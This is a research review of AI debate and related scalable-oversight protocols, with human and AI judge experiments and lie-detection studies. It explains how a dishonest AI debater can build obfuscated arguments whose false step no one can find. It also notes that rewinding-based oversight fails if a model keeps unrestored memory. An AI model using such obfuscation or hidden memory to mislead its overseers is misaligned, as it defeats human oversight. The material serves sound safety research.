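Barnes and colleagues conclude that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, and whose length and checking time grow at most exponentially with the length of the question. The result assumes that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer, which is plausible if both debaters are copies of the same model. It also assumes that both have unlimited computing power. No real system does, which causes the method's main weakness.

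### When the debaters are people

Nobody can copy a person, so the team needed substitutes for copying in its own experiments, and one was backtracking. If Bob gets an answer he didn't expect, the debate returns to the round that the question was about. Alice commits to her answer, and Bob can choose a different line of attack. Once a debate has run to the end without backtracking, each side has been able to predict the other's answers, which is about as good as having them in writing. But a debater who is about to lose could keep backtracking indefinitely, so this version depends on the debaters acting in good faith.

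Another substitute used teams of two. Alice's partner and Bob's partner leave the room before the debate begins. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed an answer to suit the moment, Alice's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate with both answers and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. If the guess is correct, Bob's team wins the debate. The researchers hadn't tried this when they published the idea, and a reader soon pointed out a flaw. A random guess is right half the time, so a debater whose chance of winning has dropped below half should demand the test. By late 2020 the researchers had described a simpler version in which the absent partner just answers the questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

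Copying creates a conflict when both debaters are the same model, because a liar wants to be unpredictable to her opponent but perfectly predictable to her own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. They suspect the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might never settle.

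Letting Bob choose among ten answers could also hurt honest debaters. If copies of an honest model answer wrongly 5% of the time, at least one of ten answers will be wrong about 40% of the time, and a dishonest opponent could quote that one. The judge would need to know how many times the opponent asked.

There is little evidence that the rule helps human judges. The team found it promising in several practice debates, but that falls far short of showing that judges reach the 90% target.

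### A flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination makes Alice say what she means, but it doesn't help when her meaning is clear and nobody can tell which part of her argument is false.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about two water pipes. She was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, which links the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

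*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) named the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are false, and neither debater knows which.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number like this has factors without finding them. The debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, citing such a test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which to challenge, they could also factor the number.

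Questioning doesn't expose this liar, because her claims have precise, fixed meanings and all her copies give the same answers. If Bob asks a copy whether some narrower range contains a factor, it will answer no, and this will nearly always be true. To catch a false answer, he would have to ask about a range that does contain a factor, and he doesn't know where one is.

The liar can make Bob's own complaint against him by saying that his proof must contain a mistake, though she can't find it. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will find no mistakes in Bob's and almost certainly none in the liar's.

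Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. They worried because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and those arguments had no such obvious giveaway.

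They also give a recipe in formal logic. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Exactly one assertion is false either way, and a person who knows nothing about A can't tell which.

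Alice can support each assertion with two more in a similar way, which gives four statements, still with only one false. After 20 rounds there are about a million statements. If Bob picks a branch at random each time, he has about a one in a million chance of ending at the false one.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for their physics questions as trees, the trees already had around 30 claims with less than half filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' confidence in a claim differed by at most about 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

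With limited debaters, the method can handle only problems in the complexity class MA, rather than NEXP. In MA problems, one party can write out a proof of reasonable length and a judge who may toss coins can check it. A debate can still help the judge with such a proof, but it can't show that an argument is sound if it's too large for the debaters to write down. Barnes and Christiano think this excludes much of what experts know. An expert may be rightly 90% confident because of long experience, yet have no step-by-step argument that would justify this confidence to a layperson.

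### Making the liar find the mistake

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out all her working, which gives up much of the appeal of a short debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branching argument but asks Bob to estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of finding the false step.

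1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim under debate into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, until they reach something that a person can judge.

After each split, the scoring compares Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave for the larger claim. If they are inconsistent, Alice gains the size of the gap if she correctly named the direction of his error, and loses the same amount if she named the wrong direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

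Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. He wins when neither side can find the flaw, because Alice then can't find a range where he is wrong. If she picks one at random and says that 10% is too high, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero.

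If Alice is honest, her opponent can't beat her by doubting everything. Each round, she picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth. Eventually he either gives a truthful probability that contradicts his earlier one, or still has a false probability when the human judges. The stakes rise every round, so he loses more from a late error than he has already gained.

All this requires a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If the question is what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds found that it works, ρ is 4, so a 0.5% chance of error in each study means at most a 2% chance of getting the majority wrong. In an argument of 99 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 99, and the same error rate can give the conclusion a 49.5% chance of being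 wrong. Without stability, Bob could be badly wrong about the main claim and hide this by being slightly wrong about each part.

If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, honesty guarantees her a minimum average score, however powerful Bob is. If she often lies, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her average below that minimum. This limit on liars also holds for unstable arguments. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting claims, including true ones that Alice can defend only with an unstable argument. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and debate only the rest.

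The meaning of "not too much greater" depends on *q*, the number of subclaims in each split. In the proof, Bob's computing needs grow with 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might need far less. But if Alice makes each study in the drug example a separate subclaim and there are many studies, the guarantee requires a very large amount of computation, even though the argument is stable.

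The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Each step in constructing him uses the true answers the debate is supposed to find, so the construction can't be run, and training would have to find him some other way. Since the best Bob depends on what Alice does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Their guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which they have since corrected.

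The protocol uses isolated copies again at the end. The system queries Alice with none of the debate in her context to get the evidence for the last human judgement. She therefore can't tailor this evidence to the path the debate took, and everything she gives at this level has to belong to one consistent proof.

### The same condition with a stronger guarantee

The protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same class of problems, and its measure of fragility equals ρ. Alice loses if her argument is too fragile, and otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random. But the protocol's guarantee applies to every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine. He doesn't have to be trained against a particular Alice or estimate any probabilities.

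A limit on ρ deals with the liar who divides the possible factors into ten ranges. A factor in any range would overturn her claim, so ρ is 10, and if the rules allow at most 4, she loses before anyone looks for a factor. She could stay within the limit by repeatedly halving the range, but the rules also limit the number of levels, and a person must be able to judge what is left at the last one. After 20 halvings of the numbers up to RSA-2048, the remaining range still contains more candidates than anyone could check.

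The honest side also depends on demanding conditions. Alice must be able to find a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it, everyone must accept the rule for combining the subclaims, and the human judgement at the bottom must be right. The number of debates needed to catch a liar grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels, which is about a million when ρ is 4 and there are ten levels. Stronger protocols exist for judges that are programs whose code can be inspected, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would carry over to human judgement.

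### Rewinding a single model

Debate needs a second AI that will argue for the truth when the first one lies. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does not use a second AI. Instead, it relies on the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later, and the restored model has no memory of what happened after the save.

In one protocol, the judge gives the model a calculation, and the model settles on a long proof of the result without sending it. The judge asks for one small piece of the proof, restores the model to the moment when it settled on the proof, and asks for another piece, so the model can't adjust an answer to fit the judge's other questions. The effect is the same as if the model had handed over the finished proof and the judge had read only a few pieces of it.

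This is the 2019 idea of questioning an earlier copy, with the judge asking the questions. Guan and colleagues relate it to a type of proof that complexity theorists introduced in 1988, in which a judge questions several provers who can't communicate with one another. Guan and colleagues show that one rewindable prover can replace the separated provers in any such proof without increasing the chance of error.

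The main result concerns calculations that use many human judgements, or many answers from another source whose workings the judge can't inspect. The calculation must be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a fraction ε of those answers change. The judge then needs to check a number of answers proportional to 1/ε, however long the calculation is. If the result stays the same when 10% of the answers change, 18 checks limit a false result's chance of passing to one in three, and ten independent runs reduce it to less than one in 50,000. This holds even if the model has unlimited computing power.

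The judge must control everything the model can use as memory. If the model can write to a file that the judge doesn't restore when rewinding the model, it can keep a record of earlier questions, and the guarantee fails. An AI agent with access to the web would be hard to rewind completely. The calculation also has to be an exact series of logical operations, with human judgement entering only as yes-or-no answers, unlike an argument about icebergs in ordinary English.

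Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels, modelled on the judge in the 2018 pixel experiment. The task was to calculate whether most of the program's guesses agreed on a given digit, across up to 67 million sets of six pixels from one image. At the largest size, the judge had to consult the program only about 80 times, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. Checking took about an eighth as long as doing the calculation directly, although producing the proof took nearly 60 times as long. The test shows that the protocol runs, but not that this task needed it, because, as they acknowledge, the judge could have estimated the majority without the model's help by sampling about as many sets of pixels.

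## How accurate are judges who cannot read the source or ask questions?

The guarantees behind these protocols depend on the judge getting the last small check right. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges decide correctly after a real debate, and most have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Researchers favour its hard questions, which most readers get wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right with unlimited time. One debater defends the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

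In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people hold very short debates on these questions. Each debater wrote an argument, and a later version added a round of rebuttal. The judge could open the story for only 90 seconds. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The debaters knew they would face at most one refutation, so they risked little by arguing weakly or lying. The judges couldn't ask questions. They may also have paid the debaters little attention because they learned more from skimming the story. Michael and colleagues changed all of these conditions in their own experiment, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

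### Hidden stories and human debaters

Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. This time the judge saw only quotes from the story and could ask questions every round. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always people.

| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
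| GPT-4 | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |

When the debaters and consultants were people, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference that was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The highest achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because some of the questions have arguable answers. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began and the pool of debaters changed over that time.

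Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, largely because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions, so tests with a weak AI can make consultancy look safer than it is.

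Consultancy looks worse when measured by the judges' scores. After the penalty for extra rounds, judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so by this measure judges would have done better not to listen to the consultant.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story that a better debater might have found. When judges were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

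### AI debaters and verified quotes

Khan and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with stronger AI debaters, mostly GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 arguments and a model picked the one that seemed most persuasive. The judges were either AI models or people. The team trained the human judges, then selected those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
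|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% or more | 92.5% |

Human judges who had read only a debate did nearly as well as people who had read the story. Counting only the judges' verdicts with at least 75% confidence raised their accuracy to 94% and kept about two thirds of the questions.

The team also varied how persuasive the AI debaters were. As debaters got better at persuading, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, since skill seems to help the debater with the right answer more. Kenton and colleagues later found a much weaker form of the same trend in debate across a wider range of tasks.

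These results depend heavily on the software that checks quotes. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could use only arguments, only quotes, or both. AI judges were least accurate with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were most accurate with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered their accuracy, so with these judges the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The team kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read, but it did not run the same comparison with human judges.

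The software checks only that the quoted words are in the text. If a character falsely promises to come back, a debater can quote the promise and the software will verify it. The opponent then has to supply the line that shows the promise was a lie. When human judges in this experiment chose wrongly, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotes. AI judges also sometimes believed quotes that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

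### Do live questions help?

Khan and colleagues ran the clearest test with human judges and found that those who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Questions made debate slightly less useful for AI judges. In that test, GPT-4-Turbo asked all the questions and the other models judged the transcripts, so most judges read answers to questions they had not chosen. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in a preliminary test with another model and left questions out of their main experiments. Kenton and colleagues left them out of their debates because of Khan and colleagues' result.

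A likely explanation is that the opponent already does the questioning better than the judge can. The opponent has read the story and knows which passage the other side is avoiding, while a judge who hasn't read it can ask only about things somebody has already mentioned. The judges could also comment only twice in a three-round debate, so longer questioning might still help.

If that explanation is right, questions should matter more in consultancy, where nobody else will ask them. Nobody has tested this properly. In Khan and colleagues' version of consultancy without a human questioner, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, so the experiment compares human questioners with an AI one. Michael and colleagues describe sessions in which careful questioning drew out the truth, but the 52% figure above is for judges who could ask whatever they liked.

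Extra rounds don't seem to help AI judges either. In Khan and colleagues' debates, AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got markedly worse after that. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one and saw no significant change. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving just an answer and one critique, and the judges did as well as before.

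In a quarter of the human debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. This suggests that stopping early is risky, though the figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of correct verdicts came after one round.

### When the judge can see everything

In all the experiments described so far, the rules kept the judge from reading the story, or from reading it properly. Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks included an article that only the debaters could read. The other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, gave the judge and the debaters the same material. All the judges were AI models, and the debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5.

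When the article was hidden from them, all judges except Gemma 7B, the weakest, were more accurate with debate than when answering alone. But every judge was more accurate still when it could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed.

| AI judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
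| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Worse |

Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which they hear one AI alone, though consultancy is an easier baseline to beat. The results are more useful for oversight when the AI could choose which answer to defend. If it chose the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often when an opponent argued back than when they heard the AI alone. If it chose the right answer, judges were slightly less accurate with an opponent.

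Elasky and colleagues found larger gains from debate in May 2026, again with nothing hidden from the judges. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the puzzle experiments, the judges were much weaker than the debaters. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%. The critic was free to agree with the proposed answer. In the comparison without a critic, the AI defended an answer it had produced itself, so debate was not being compared with an AI that had to lie half the time.

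In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting right answers barely changed. In training, accepting a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one.

### Debating or settling the disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a cooperative method in which two AI systems try to settle their disagreements themselves. The systems first answer a difficult exam question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the exact point where their arguments diverge, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five turns, and a weaker AI judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

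The researchers tested this on 620 questions where exactly one of the two systems had started with the right answer. The judge could always see the full question.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, neither replying to the other | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Accuracy rose from 19.6% for judges working alone to 49.2% with debate, mostly because a debate narrowed the choice from all the options on the exam to two. A coin toss between the debaters' answers would have been right 50% of the time. The judges also did better when they read two arguments that didn't respond to each other, so the debaters' replies seem to have lowered accuracy in this experiment.

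The judge contributed almost nothing in the cooperative method. When the two systems reached agreement, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the 62.1% accuracy measures how often the right system persuaded the wrong one. Trusting the better system's first answer would have given 64.6%, though a judge wouldn't necessarily know which system was better.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that both systems are trying to find the truth. They think a dishonest system would defeat both debate and cooperation, but they didn't test this. Debate at least gives the other system a reason to object. If a cooperative system concedes to a dishonest one, the judge has nothing to examine.

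The results also depended on the judge's strength. With one pair of systems, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better with cooperation than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Stronger judges may learn from debates that only confuse weaker ones. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that Gemma 7B did worse after debates than on its own.

### People reading short debates

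In an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements across five set-ups, none of which had a hidden document. Of these judgements, 92 came from people who each read one ordinary debate and judged it alone. Another 80 people each questioned a single AI consultant. The debaters and the consultant were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

The questions came from ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only supported research into them before concluding they weren't viable. Participants picked one of the two statements, read a short debate, and then picked again. They had agreed not to look anything up, and no software checked the debaters' claims.

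| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

Debate changed people's minds toward the right answer almost five times as often as toward the wrong one. The consultant changed more minds overall, but about as often toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. It also raised people's confidence more than debate did without making them more accurate, even though they could ask questions.

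People in the debate group began with accuracy well below 50%, partly because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the subject. With only 92 people, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also easily be chance in groups of this size. The evidence is strong only for the improvement within the debate group.

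*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges were 4 to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. People with mainstream views gained up to 15.2%, while sceptics who began with the wrong answer gained 4.7%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who held a false belief gained more, going from 20% to 44%, while those who held a true one went from 62% to 70%. Beliefs about quantum computers are probably easier to give up than beliefs about a pandemic, which may explain the difference, but the groups in the newer experiment are too small to be sure of it.

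*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also shows the danger of relying on a single adviser. When people were unsure of an answer, an AI persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. This is a problem for overseers, who most need help with questions they are unsure about.

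### Does debate only return what the rules took away?

Debate has looked most effective in experiments that hid the source from the judge, but those results are hard to interpret. When the source is a hidden story, the debaters reveal parts of it to the judge. That information will help the judge answer more questions correctly, even if the judge cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

Khan and colleagues calculate that debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between AI judges who knew nothing of the story and AI judges who could read all of it. The judges without the story did best when they saw quotes and no arguments, which suggests that most of the gain came from the text itself. Kenton and colleagues describe the ban on reading the source as artificial, and point out that future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read.

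Michael and colleagues defend hiding the story from the judge because a person who supervises a far more knowledgeable system will also lack most of what the system knows, and won't have time to learn it. Hiding the story reproduces this gap while still letting researchers check the answer. It also forces the judge to rely on the debate, which a judge with 90 seconds to skim the text may not do.

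In the study, human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and human consultancies revealed 5.8%. Judges made more mistakes with a consultant even though they saw more of the text, so the benefit of debate can't just be how much of the text it reveals. An opponent brings out passages that the other side would leave out, and a claim becomes more believable when the opponent cannot refute it.

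Hiding the source from judges is a fair imitation of a case where an AI has read an archive too large for any person to read, but the judge can still check a page that someone points to. It doesn't imitate an AI that reasons better than the judge. A judge who has never seen a story can understand a quote from it at once, but might not be able to follow a step in a proof even with the whole proof available. Expert intuition, which Michael and colleagues list as an open problem for debate, may not rest on any text that a debater could quote.

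Carro and colleagues' human judges fall between these cases. Nobody hid a document from them, but they knew little about subjects the debaters knew well. The researchers think debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. That would explain why their human judges improved more than most of their AI judges. It would also mean that the problem still partly applies to their result, since some of the improvement may come from facts that either debater could have supplied.

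Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence that debate can do more than give judges text they are missing, because the judges in their study already had the full text. But those judges were evaluating computer programs and logic puzzles, where a critic can name an input that makes the program fail or an example that doesn't fit the proposed rule, and the judge can then check that one case. Nobody has shown a similar gain on questions where the debaters reason better than the judge and there is nothing so definite to check.

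### Can an AI judge replace a person?

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol. The AI judges were also overconfident, while people who read debates were slightly underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, yet was more than 98% confident both times. These models are old, and the newer evidence is more complicated.

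Carro and colleagues gave their debates to a range of AI judges as well as to people.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's sharp drop in accuracy are statistically clear. Human judges gained far more from debate than any AI judge, but they were far less accurate than most of the AI judges, both before the debate and (except for Gemma) after it.

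The AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the judges needed the debate less. Neither a judge's gain nor its final score shows how it would do on questions it can't already answer, which are the ones that matter for supervising a more capable system. An AI judge could score 95% on a test like this while ignoring the debaters, then fail on questions its training didn't cover.

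To get around this, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about each subject, which lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. It isn't obvious what these results measure, because the judges were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that didn't change its answers may have been following the first instruction.

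Role-play also appears to help AI judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than both human judges and AI judges without personas. Changing the instructions can therefore change an AI judge's accuracy considerably, which is a reason to test the exact judge and prompt that will be used.

A model that learns to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues planned, can only be as good as the people it copies. A perfect copy of the participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment would be wrong 42% of the time. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates. It became a worse judge when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. Training it only on the correct answers made it a better judge, but that is only possible where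 somebody already knows the answers.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that judges should be human, or that AI models can do the job. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking two things before relying on a particular AI judge: whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge tests the critic's objections or merely repeats them. Both checks take little effort. It would also make sense to include questions that the judge is unlikely to have seen in training, and to record the judge's answer before each debate, as Carro and colleagues did. Comparing answers from before and after the debate shows whether accuracy rose or fell. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, for example, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

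## Do people judge honesty worse when they cannot see or hear the speaker?

The judges in these experiments read text, so they never saw or heard the debaters. That would be a serious loss if people could recognise a liar by demeanour (face, posture, voice and hesitations). Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, polled about 200 people before his talk *Would you believe it?* (2022), and 85% said that a witness's demeanour may offer important information about honesty.

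Psychologists usually test this by recording people who lie or tell the truth, then asking strangers to judge each statement. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 reports, with 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% usually expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe people.

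Hardly anyone does much better. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals were no more accurate than ordinary people who judged the same statements. Some studies have reported accuracy of around 70%, but they involved few statements, and Bond and DePaulo think chance is the most plausible explanation for the high scores.

These rates are even less useful when lies are rare. If 10 out of 100 statements are lies, a judge with average ability would catch about five of them but also call 35 true statements lies, so about seven in eight accusations would be false.

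### What the picture adds

Bond and DePaulo also compared judges who had only the picture, only the sound, or both.

| What the judges had | Judgements that were right | Statements judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound without picture | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

These figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways too. But 50 studies compared media directly, and they show the same pattern. Judges were least accurate with silent video. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound alone, and picture with sound. The evidence on transcripts is thinner than the rest, with only ten comparisons between transcripts and silent video. Still, judges are clearly less accurate without the speaker's words, and there is no clear sign that being unable to see the speaker's face makes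 them less accurate.

Bond and DePaulo explain this by suggesting that people imagine a liar as someone tormented by guilt and fear, and have little except this stereotype to judge by when they watch silent video. Honest people can look tormented too, especially if they fear nobody will believe them. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no particular reason to be convincing, but 47% of those who did. Having a reason to be convincing made no difference to how honest speakers seemed from their voices.

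Talking to the speaker doesn't seem to help much either. In 11 studies, people who spoke with a possible liar were not significantly better at spotting lies than people who only watched, but they were more inclined to believe the speaker. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question AI debaters were no more accurate than those who read a transcript.

### Bad judges or scarce clues?

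Two common explanations for why people are so poor at judging honesty are that they rely on the wrong signs, such as a speaker looking away, and that there are few good signs to find. If the first were right, training could solve the problem.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations by comparing the behaviour that makes people seem dishonest with the behaviour that accompanies lying. Judges tended to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact was only weakly related to their verdicts (−0.15), although people say they rely on it. The behaviours that made judges suspicious were largely those that accompanied real lies, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses.

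People mostly use the right signs of lying without being able to say what they are, but those signs are weak. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) cites an earlier review of 158 possible signs, in which nearly three quarters had no connection with lying and most of the others had only a slight one. What people say seems to be more informative than how they behave. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more, and both show up in a transcript.

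Hartwig and Bond conclude that increasing the differences between liars and honest people would help more than teaching judges what to look for. Careful questioning is one way to do this because a liar has to keep inventing details that fit, as in the cat-or-dog game.

All of this research tests a narrow task, in which a judge hears a short statement from a stranger and can't check anything. Bond and DePaulo note that when people describe how they discovered a lie in everyday life, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. In a debate, a verified quote or an informed opponent can provide such evidence in writing.

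### Lies about murder

Critics of this research often object that the lies are trivial. A student who lies for an experiment has little to fear, so their face may have nothing to reveal. *Video killed the radio star?* (Evanoff, Porter and Black, 2014) therefore used 20 televised appeals by people with a missing relative. Ten speakers were sincere, and the other ten had killed the person they were appealing for. The researchers gave each of 231 students the appeals in one of four forms.

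| | Transcript | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeals recognised | 63.4% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Deceptive appeals recognised | 44.8% | 52.9% | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.1% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 51.2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but trust did. Students who read transcripts believed about 12 of the 20 speakers, compared with about 10 in the other groups. The transcript readers recognised more of the honest appeals but missed more of the deceptive ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

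They cancelled out only because half the speakers were lying. If nine in ten speakers were honest, and each group judged honest speakers and liars as accurately as before, readers would be right about 61% of the time and viewers of the full video about 51%. If nine in ten were lying, readers would be right 47% of the time and viewers still 51%. So a medium that makes people more trusting can raise or lower their accuracy, depending on how many speakers are lying, even if it doesn't help them tell liars from honest speakers.

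The appeals averaged only 17 seconds, so there was little to analyse in any medium. People may do better with longer material. Evanoff and colleagues cite a study in which police officers watched recorded interviews with suspects and correctly judged around 65% of both truths and lies. That study doesn't show how much of the officers' success came from seeing the suspects.

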